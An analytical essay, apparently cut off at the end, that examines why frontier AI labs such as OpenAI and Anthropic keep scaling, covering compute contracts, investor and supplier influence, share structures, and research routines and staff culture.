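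The deals grew over the summer, which raised the cost of leaving them. Cape Fear Advisors put the combined fee at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. Three months of payments would then come to about $9.3 billion, which is a large sum but far less than a three-year obligation, at roughly 8% of the $120.5 billion maximum.

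Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because Anthropic has told investors that it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. Anthropic would then be leaving one contract because it had already signed others, and its total compute might not fall.

SpaceX, which trains competing models, can also end the deal and take its chips back with 90 days' notice. That risk gives Anthropic a good reason to sign longer contracts elsewhere, so the short notice period may have pushed it into commitments that are much harder to leave.

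Microsoft's break with Oracle is a weak example of a company escaping a computing contract, because Microsoft let the contract run out instead of breaking it. The companies agreed in 2023 that Microsoft would rent AI computing from Oracle. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, explains that Microsoft let the contract expire and has been switching off the rented capacity, which used older Nvidia chips and no longer met its specifications. Microsoft made a new decision when the contract ended, as a company without momentum would.

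ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026), a Russian summary, reports that Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, while Microsoft dropped projects it considered risky. This was therefore not a general retreat either. ServerNews also reports that a separate $3 billion deal with Oracle collapsed in June, reportedly because Oracle would not meet a US government security standard, though Oracle disputes this.

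Microsoft let a deal expire, OpenAI revised a plan that was probably never all under contract, and Anthropic can give notice from early 2027. None of these cases involves a broken contract, so they don't show what would happen if a lab tried to leave a large take-or-pay commitment that it could afford to keep. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, sees limited near-term risk to the large cloud providers' contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing power would be more exposed if the shortage eased, because they depend on expensive loans and continued demand.

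Suppliers can also fail to deliver. Anthropic warned investors that some of its providers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that if they can't get it, the capacity may come late, cost more or never arrive. A lab may then scale less than it promised to, whatever its leaders want. Scaling therefore depends on lenders as well as labs, especially after the fall in AI shares that autumn.

### Do long lead times slow scaling down?

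Lead times give labs a reason to buy early, but Epoch AI argues that they should also make scaling slower. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Altman met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors will prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see how the resulting products sell before deciding whether to fund the next one. If each tenfold increase takes a year longer to build than the one before, investors will also wait longer to see those sales and make that decision.

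Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adding the delays moves the date to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their total compute, but eventually they would slow too.

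Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Investors might learn to predict returns from better tests instead of waiting for sales. Companies can start on permits before they have the funding, and governments can speed up projects. Robots and AI systems might one day make construction faster. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but accepted that the effect might be only half as strong as it had estimated.

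Labs' behaviour has not quite fit the argument. Anthropic has signed for capacity into the 2030s without waiting to see what its first gigawatts earn, and OpenAI's spending on compute has recently grown about threefold a year, well above the 2.2-fold in Epoch AI's calculation. Long contracts partly get around the problem by letting a lab start the next data centre before it knows how well the last one has done, but the lab must then commit based on a forecast instead of a result.

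The step-by-step caution remains, but it is now written into the contracts. Anthropic can cancel tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver, it delays choosing chips for its leased sites, and more than $200 billion of its commitments are still conditional or terminable. These options let it reconsider some of the later steps without losing its place in the queue. If AI revenue disappoints, a slowdown would probably begin with them.

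Long lead times also make labs' behaviour harder to interpret. Much of the capacity that opens in 2028 will come from contracts signed in 2025 and 2026, so it will reflect what labs believed then. A lab could lose faith in scaling in 2027 and still open larger sites for two more years. The contracts it signs in 2027, and the ones it lets lapse, would be better evidence of its current views.

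## What do investors want, and how much power do they have?

A lab needs investors even if it spends little of their money, because few companies would build a data centre for a lab that might run out of money before the data centre opened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock-market listing in November 2026 and had spent very little of it. Customers' payments had covered most of its costs until then, and the investors' money had served mostly as a reserve to back its computing contracts.

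A lab that needs investors' backing might have to build larger systems to keep it. Whether investors push for scale depends on what they gain from it and what they could do to a lab that refused.

### How investors could push a lab

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the valuation was about 22 times annual revenue at that rate.

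That price depends on a lot of growth. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year for five years and expects the market to value a more mature Anthropic at eight times its annual revenue. After five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion and take in about $300 billion a year, four and a half times as much as now. If revenue stopped growing today and the market applied the same multiple, Anthropic would be worth about $540 billion, little more than a third of the valuation investors paid.

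These investors need more revenue, but not necessarily a larger model. After a listing, investors trade with one another, and their trades don't change what the company raised (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A falling share price therefore takes no cash from the company. The price matters to a lab mainly when it pays its staff in stock or needs to sell more shares.

Investors' most direct power comes from a lab's need to sell more shares. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, cited in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), notes that venture capitalists often pay in stages and may use the next payment to press an AI company to give safety a lower priority. They could also threaten to withhold money from a lab that wanted to buy less compute.

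Anthropic's listing made it much less vulnerable to that threat. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would bring its reserves to almost $250 billion. Even with no revenue, those reserves would cover its scheduled compute payments into 2029, but leave nothing for salaries. OpenAI is still private and has to do more to persuade investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

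Investors can also make their funding depend on how much hardware a lab installs. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones. This rewards Anthropic for installing the chips, whether or not they are the best use of its money. But AMD paid $2.5 billion of the total when Anthropic listed, so the first milestones will bring in no new cash.

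### When the supplier is also the investor

AMD's deal is an example of circular investment, in which a company invests in its own customer. The supplier pays cash for shares in a lab. The lab spends cash on the supplier's chips or computing time, and the supplier records a sale. If the lab grows, the supplier's shares in it also become more valuable.

In *Circular relationships among AI firms* (2026), Frost, Kansal and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, measured how common this is. They found 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025, and called a relationship circular if one company also supplied the other at any time in that period. Circular deals made up 16.1% of the deals between AI companies but 46.4% of their value. In most circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

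The 46.4% figure probably overstates how much money suppliers put in. If one investor in a funding round was also a supplier, the researchers counted the whole round as circular, because they could not see how much each investor had paid. Their definition of circular also doesn't require any link between the investment and the purchases.

Frost and colleagues give an ordinary reason for such deals. A supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, so it may judge the risk better than a bank. A cloud company would have known about rising demand for Anthropic's models before most other investors.

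Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services by 2036. Amazon's investment could therefore cover at most about a sixth of that spending. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that the investment also helped Anthropic indirectly, as a vote of confidence that made other investors more willing to give it money.

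Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees when their cloud customers buy Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* reports that these sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, then fell to 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that the three companies were at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

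The biggest payoff so far has come from the shares. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Its paper gain of about $143 billion is larger than all the revenue Anthropic has promised Amazon over ten years. Google owned 13.4%, worth about $147 billion, and had paid about $33 billion for it. Microsoft was one of seven suppliers that bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing.

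An investor that is also a supplier has an unusual reason to tolerate waste. Suppose Anthropic spent an extra $1 billion on Amazon's computers, got nothing from it, and fell in value by the same amount. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, would lose $146 million on its shares. But at a 30% profit margin, it would make $300 million on the sale. Amazon would lose overall only if its margin were below 14.6%.

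The result changes if the waste worries other shareholders. A fall of just over $2 billion in Anthropic's value, less than 0.2% of the total, would cancel Amazon's profit on the sale. Amazon's large stake gives it good reason to want Anthropic to spend its money well, and much more reason than a supplier that owned 1% of a lab would have.

### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) explains that this was a letter of intent, not a binding contract. Nvidia would release the money in steps as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of computing systems built with Nvidia's chips, starting in the second half of 2026.

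If Nvidia had divided the money evenly, OpenAI would have received $10 billion for each gigawatt, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt site costs before it opens. OpenAI would have given up shares in return. It would have received the cash when it most needed to pay for hardware, and only if it kept building.

The plan collapsed within months. Nvidia warned shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement, and by late January 2026 the talks had stalled. Some people at Nvidia doubted OpenAI's business model. In February Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead, regardless of how much hardware OpenAI deployed. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

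When Nvidia changed its plan, OpenAI lost the prospect of $70 billion, along with the rule that would have paid it for each new gigawatt. OpenAI still raised its spending forecast that July. This suggests that milestone payments were not an important reason for it to build, though this is only a rough test.

The test is imperfect because OpenAI found the money elsewhere. Amazon committed $50 billion and the Japanese investment company SoftBank $30 billion to the same funding round, which closed in March at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI might have cut back if nobody had replaced Nvidia, but it clearly wanted more gigawatts even without a payment for each one.

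Nvidia's retreat from its original plan also shows a supplier limiting its own risk. If Nvidia had wanted only to sell as many chips as possible, it would have had reason to keep the plan.

### Do the suppliers always win?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that cloud companies profit from AI no matter who builds the best model. Developers need more compute as their models grow, and they rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If compute remains scarce, these companies control the supply. If models become more efficient, each customer costs less to serve, and lower prices may attract enough new use to fill the data centres anyway. On this view, cloud companies have an incentive to promote AI either way.

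The AI Now Institute cites investors' reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in January 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seem to have thought that cheaper models would hurt the company selling chips and help those with products and customers.

This supports the argument about the largest cloud companies, but it also shows that a supplier can lose badly. The AI Now Institute itself describes CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company backed by Nvidia, as burdened with debt and almost entirely dependent on a few large customers such as Microsoft, so CoreWeave can't simply wait for the next winner.

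Nvidia has taken on some of the same risk by lending to its customers and guaranteeing their loans. That support looked less certain when Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* (Gioino, 2026) reported doubts the same day about the value of Nvidia's guarantees to smaller cloud companies. Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to fall sharply if its new chief executive is less willing to finance the buyers.

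Amazon's two kinds of income from Anthropic, payments for computing time and gains on Anthropic shares, are likely to fail together. If Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing time, its shares would probably be worth very little too. Amazon is rich enough to survive that, which is an important part of the AI Now Institute's case, but it would still lose money.

The argument best explains why cloud companies offer labs so much money and computing capacity. It doesn't show that these companies can make a lab accept either, which depends on who controls the lab.

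### Who has the votes

Anthropic's founders kept control when the company went public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the terms, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains the five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
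| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders elect the other three directors by general vote, so the founders can choose all three even if every other shareholder objects. The founders' Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

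The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and appoint their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety.

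The trustees' power has limits, but outside investors may no longer be able to enforce them. Fried and Reiter wrote in May, before the listing, that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could fire the trustees, although the full rules were not public. After Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. The Class E shares may be meant to give them that power.

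Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them a legal reason to accept lower profits, but it doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Directors who believed that building frontier models served humanity could cite the same duty as a reason to scale.

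Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't vote on who runs it. They can influence it in other ways. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, but that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Amazon and Google can also put their own models first when chips are scarce, which may lead Anthropic to buy more compute elsewhere than it would otherwise want.

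OpenAI gives its investors little formal control either. When it replaced its capped-profit structure in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. On paper, the Foundation could stop a training run even if every investor supported it.

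Fried doubts that the directors would use this power. He told Gioino that Sam Altman had chosen the current board, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. He also thinks investors could change the rules. He wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

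OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 shows how an investor can have power without votes. The directors fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety, and no investor could vote them out. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time. The board gave in and reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

The dispute was about who should lead OpenAI, not how much compute it should buy, so it is only indirect evidence about scale. But Microsoft mattered because it could hire the staff, not because of voting rights. The employees also had a financial interest. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review that calls workers paid in shares "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. If that is right, a lab that pays its staff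 in shares will face some of the same pressure from them as from investors.

### Who is pushing whom?

Investors can't easily force OpenAI or Anthropic to scale, but they may not need to if the founders already want to. OpenAI's founders wanted far more compute nearly two years before they had a company that could take investors' money, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling before Anthropic had any investors.

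The terms of Anthropic's listing also suggest that the founders were not reluctant. Investors who expected to fight management over strategy would want votes, or at least a lower price for shares that carried little power. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 and sold at $83. The buyers seem to have been happy to let the founders spend the money. This evidence is limited because many technology investors accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

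Investors could still shape the industry without changing any founder's mind. If they give the most money to founders who want the largest systems, those founders will run the frontier labs. A researcher who would rather build something smaller may raise less, fall behind and drop out of the frontier. Someone who looked only at the frontier labs would find founders who all wanted to build large systems, and might conclude that investors had no influence.

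Google's case helps separate these explanations because it could pay for its models from its profits, largely from search advertising, without a new funding round. If scaling depended on pressure from venture capitalists or suppliers, Google should have scaled less than OpenAI. Instead, it pooled the compute of its two labs and built one of the largest AI computing sites of 2024. Meta also paid for its expansion out of advertising profits, under a chief executive whose special shares prevent other shareholders from outvoting him.

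Both companies have investors. Google's parent, Alphabet, has public shareholders who would object if it lost its search business to a chatbot. But Google would fear that competition even if it had never sold a share. Its case shows that a lab can scale without outside money when it has large profits of its own, which OpenAI did not have in 2019.

Two start-ups raised large sums mainly on their founders' reputations, without first having to show investors a gigawatt data centre. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 with about ten employees and no product, and another $2 billion the following year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, also before it had released a product. Sutskever had even said publicly that the old way of scaling was ending.

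Investors will therefore pay for talent even when a company has no plan to outbuild everyone else, although both start-ups intended to spend part of the money on compute. But the two companies' $5 billion was only about 4% of what OpenAI raised in its early 2026 round. OpenAI had about a billion users by then, so the difference may reflect investors' interest in its revenue more than in the size of its models.

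## How do research routines and professional identity favour scale?

Researchers decide which ideas a lab tries with its investors' money, and their decisions could favour scale for two reasons. The lab's routines for testing ideas may select for methods that need a lot of compute. Researchers may also want large systems because of what they believe, what they are good at, what earns them respect or what they own.

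The evidence for these pressures is mostly anecdotal and weaker than the evidence for computing contracts. No lab has published a record of the ideas it tested and rejected, so outsiders get much of what they know from former employees, anonymous interviews and executives defending their own companies.

### From a small experiment to a large run

A lab can't afford to try every idea on its biggest model. Researchers usually test a new method on a small model, repeat the test on several larger ones, and extend the trend to predict how the method would perform in the next flagship run. If the prediction looks good, they ask for a larger share of the compute budget and test the method again, but only a few methods reach the flagship run.

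In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to describe a research process that depends heavily on luck, guessed settings and "faith that trend lines hold". Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain.

Even when the trend lines do hold, which ideas a lab keeps depends on the size of the model it plans to build. Suppose a lab is testing two methods. Method A builds in some human knowledge of grammar, so a small model doesn't have to learn it. Method B gives the model more freedom to learn for itself. The invented numbers below give each method's compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the lab's existing method would need to get the same result.

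| Training compute | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP (tested) | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10^21 FLOP (tested) | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 FLOP (tested) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (predicted) | 0.35 | 3.1 |

Method A beats Method B in every test the lab runs, but A's compute-efficiency multiplier falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, while B's rises by 25%. In a flagship run of 10^26 FLOP, A would waste almost two-thirds of the compute, while B would have the same effect as tripling it. The lab should therefore choose B, though A would be the better choice if the lab planned to stop at 10^21 FLOP.

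The lab first plans to build a very large model, and its researchers then, as a matter of routine, find methods that suit it. After a few rounds, the lab has many methods that work well for large models and few that would improve a small one. If a manager then asks whether a smaller model would be good enough, the answer is probably no, partly because the lab stopped developing the methods that would have helped.

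Something similar seems to have happened across the field. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested methods introduced between 2012 and 2023. Most of the efficiency gains they could explain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They concluded that methods for small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

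Labs have good reason to favour methods that improve with scale, because those methods really are better for large runs, as Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson*. The routine works less well for judging ideas that have no trend line. For example, some researchers want models to keep learning after release, as people do. Standard measures of prediction error on fixed text may not show whether that is working, and early versions might look like failures at every size the lab can afford to test.

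Earlier bets also affect what a lab can test. jhallard gives the example of choosing between dense networks, which use all their parameters on every token, and sparse ones, which use only some. That choice shapes the lab's infrastructure and its staff's expertise, which in turn affect what the lab can try a year later.

### Who gets the compute

OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), an Irish Times reprint of a Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees, says executives often refused requests from researchers outside the main language-model teams or gave them too little compute to find out whether an idea worked. A small grant can be as damaging as a refusal, because a researcher who can't run a series of tests has no trend to show when making the next request.

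The best-known example is Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, the ability to learn from new data without forgetting old knowledge. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising.

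In a later interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek said that all the major labs were improving the same transformer technology, which they had committed to about six years earlier. He blamed this on the pressure to have the best model and on organisation charts that give each team a narrow job and make it hard to work across teams.

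Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He told the Financial Times that long-term research still received most of the company's compute and that hundreds of projects had come from researchers themselves. Chen linked this research to OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher. Both accounts could be true, because a project could be long-term in his sense and still rely on language models.

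Pachocki may also have been right. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's head of research until 2024, later argued that the main ideas needed for AGI already existed, namely transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* adds that he expected diminishing returns from pretraining, so he was hardly committed to making every part of the process bigger. An executive who held those beliefs would have good reason to refuse compute to a rival approach. The quarrel with Tworek looks more like OpenAI's leaders choosing their existing approach again than like momentum, unless they would have refused him whatever his experiments showed.

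Tworek's own career also suggests that the process does not block every new idea. Reasoning was an unproven approach inside OpenAI before it became o1. But o1 kept the transformer and gave the company another profitable use for compute, which continual learning might not have done.

Shortages can also encourage efficiency. Nvidia makes the chips that most labs use, but its own researchers can't get enough of them, according to Goldman (2026) in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, said that when he asks for more, the chief executive tells him they are already sold. He said the shortage pushed his team to make Nvidia's Nemotron models unusually efficient. The project got more support only as colleagues began to see it as important to the company's future. Catanzaro also expected efficiency to raise total demand,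 because people find new uses for something when it becomes cheaper.

Internal disputes over chips probably add to the demand for compute. Both the winning and losing teams want a larger total, and an executive who buys more can help one without taking chips from the other. If a company's internal arguments are all about who gets the chips, nobody has much reason to propose buying fewer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called allocating GPUs "pain and suffering", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which he complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research.

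### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the next four years.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to that. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than a fifth. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. McGrew usually told the team, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that lack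 of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Nobody had clearly defined the promise or told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Even 20% a year would soon have been a small share of OpenAI's compute, because the company had tied the amount to what it had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of that year. If the promise referred to roughly that amount, the team's share would have been about 20,600, or 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and just over 1% at the end of 2025.

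OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The company moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after Sutskever helped to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, because the team lost the one leader with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

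OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, so the leaders' reasons are unknown. They may have thought other work was more valuable. They may also have started each quarter from the previous budget, which would have made it hard for any new team to reach 20%. Either way, the quarterly meeting affected the allocation more than the public promise did. OpenAI later dissolved another safety team, AGI Readiness. Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, reports that Rosie Campbell, a former member of that team, testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

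The superalignment team's methods required large models and many chips, and the team was not asking OpenAI to build less. A lab that took safety research more seriously might therefore have bought more compute.

### Structural inertia

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the routines that make an organisation reliable also make it slow to change. In their account, customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. To be reliable, an organisation has to do things in much the same way every day, so it develops routines. Unreliable organisations tend to fail, so most of those that survive are slow to change.

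In this theory, inertia results from success as well as hindering it. Hannan and Freeman called an organisation inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change, so a company might move quickly by ordinary standards and still be inert in a fast-moving field. They expected an organisation to resist change most in its core, which consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. A company that changes these loses some of the reliability it has built up and faces dangers like those of a new company.

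Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested part of this in *Resetting the Clock* (1993), a study of more than 1,000 Finnish newspapers. Newspapers that made major changes, especially older ones, became more likely to fail at first, but the risk then declined with time. Newspapers are very different from AI labs, but the study shows that reluctance to change can be sensible even when the old course is no longer ideal.

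Frontier labs have changed a lot for companies of their size. OpenAI shifted from larger pretraining runs to reasoning, Google merged two labs that it had kept apart for nine years, and Meta started a new one. All of them still train transformers on growing clusters. Hannan and Freeman would predict this pattern of frequent change around a stable core, but a lab would behave the same way if it kept finding that transformers on large clusters worked best.

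New labs should help distinguish these explanations, because Hannan and Freeman expected young, small organisations to be less inert. If founders who left OpenAI had quickly turned to other designs, this would suggest that inertia had held them back. There is little evidence so far. By January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab had released one product, a tool for adapting existing models, and Safe Superintelligence had released nothing and disclosed very little about what it was building.

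### Who joins a lab

Staff might favour scale for four reasons. People who believe in it may be more likely to join frontier labs and stay. Some of their skills may be valuable only at labs with large clusters. Working on the largest model may bring status, and employees who own shares may gain from the growth that larger systems are supposed to bring.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls trying to learn about deep learning in the early 2010s. He asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions and kept being sent to his smartest college friends, which he took as "a very strong signal". Several people he had looked up to at mathematics camp now work at OpenAI. People who choose a field partly because their friends are in it are likely to end up among colleagues who already agree with them.

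The best systematic evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). They invited 182 researchers to discuss whether AI could automate AI research, and 25 accepted. Each was interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found seven of the participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

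Most of the researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas. All the lab researchers described regular discussions of AI that improves itself, and encouragement from management to have them. Many academics had thought about it much less, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot".

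Participants explained the difference in several ways. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched progress first-hand and seen earlier objections proved wrong. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate, while a professor said academics feel they have to criticise to look knowledgeable.

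The interviews can't show which explanation matters most. Researchers who already held these views may have joined the labs, or others may have been persuaded after joining. Separating the two would require interviewing people before they joined and again a few years later. The groups are also tiny, and one team member did all the open-ended coding. (The team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' views for its charts.) Not everyone fit the pattern, as one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

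Although Field and colleagues also didn't ask directly whether labs should build larger systems, their findings are relevant because a researcher who expects steady improvement to be enough has little reason to demand a different approach. Eleven participants named compute as something that could limit automated research. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' pay, which would be a reason to want more chips.

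But people can be confident that AI will improve without being confident that it will be safe. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and some of them worked at the labs trying to achieve it.

Departures from OpenAI show the same distinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had gone. Many had lost confidence in how OpenAI handled safety, but they did not necessarily doubt scaling. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, also moved to Anthropic in January 2026. These departures removed critics from OpenAI but gave another frontier lab experienced staff.

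### Skills and status

Training a frontier model means getting tens of thousands of chips to work on one problem without wasting time or corrupting the result, and the labs recruit people who can do this. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, collected public job descriptions and found that researchers and engineers now need many of the same skills. In its advertisement for research engineers, OpenAI mentioned "designing and improving a massive-scale distributed machine learning system" and said that the most important deep learning results come at massive scale. Google DeepMind wanted experience with distributed training.

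Only a few companies can use the most specialised of these skills. If a lab switched to methods that ran on a handful of machines, the skills of some of its best-paid people would be worth less. Thomas Hughes saw the same pattern in electric power, where engineers who had specialised in a system added to its momentum.

Job advertisements show which skills labs want, but not how their staff behave. Nobody has published evidence of engineers resisting a cheaper method to protect their expertise. Most of these skills would also be useful for running many smaller experiments or serving customers, so they give staff more of a stake in large clusters than in large models.

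The evidence on status is even more anecdotal. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that people outside OpenAI's main projects always felt like "a second-class citizen", and staff working on its image and video models felt neglected. jhallard argues that many core researchers already have tens of millions of dollars and care more about mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million.

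Leaders help to decide what counts as prestigious. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that Brockman sees the data-centre build-out as central to how OpenAI will beat its rivals. Dario Amodei has mocked OpenAI's spending as "YOLOing", so not every leader admires spending on that scale. Tworek made his name with a new training method rather than the largest model, and he has praised Anthropic for doing well with less compute and a smaller team. Researchers seem to admire results, and size brings status mainly when they think it produced those results.

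### What Meta offered

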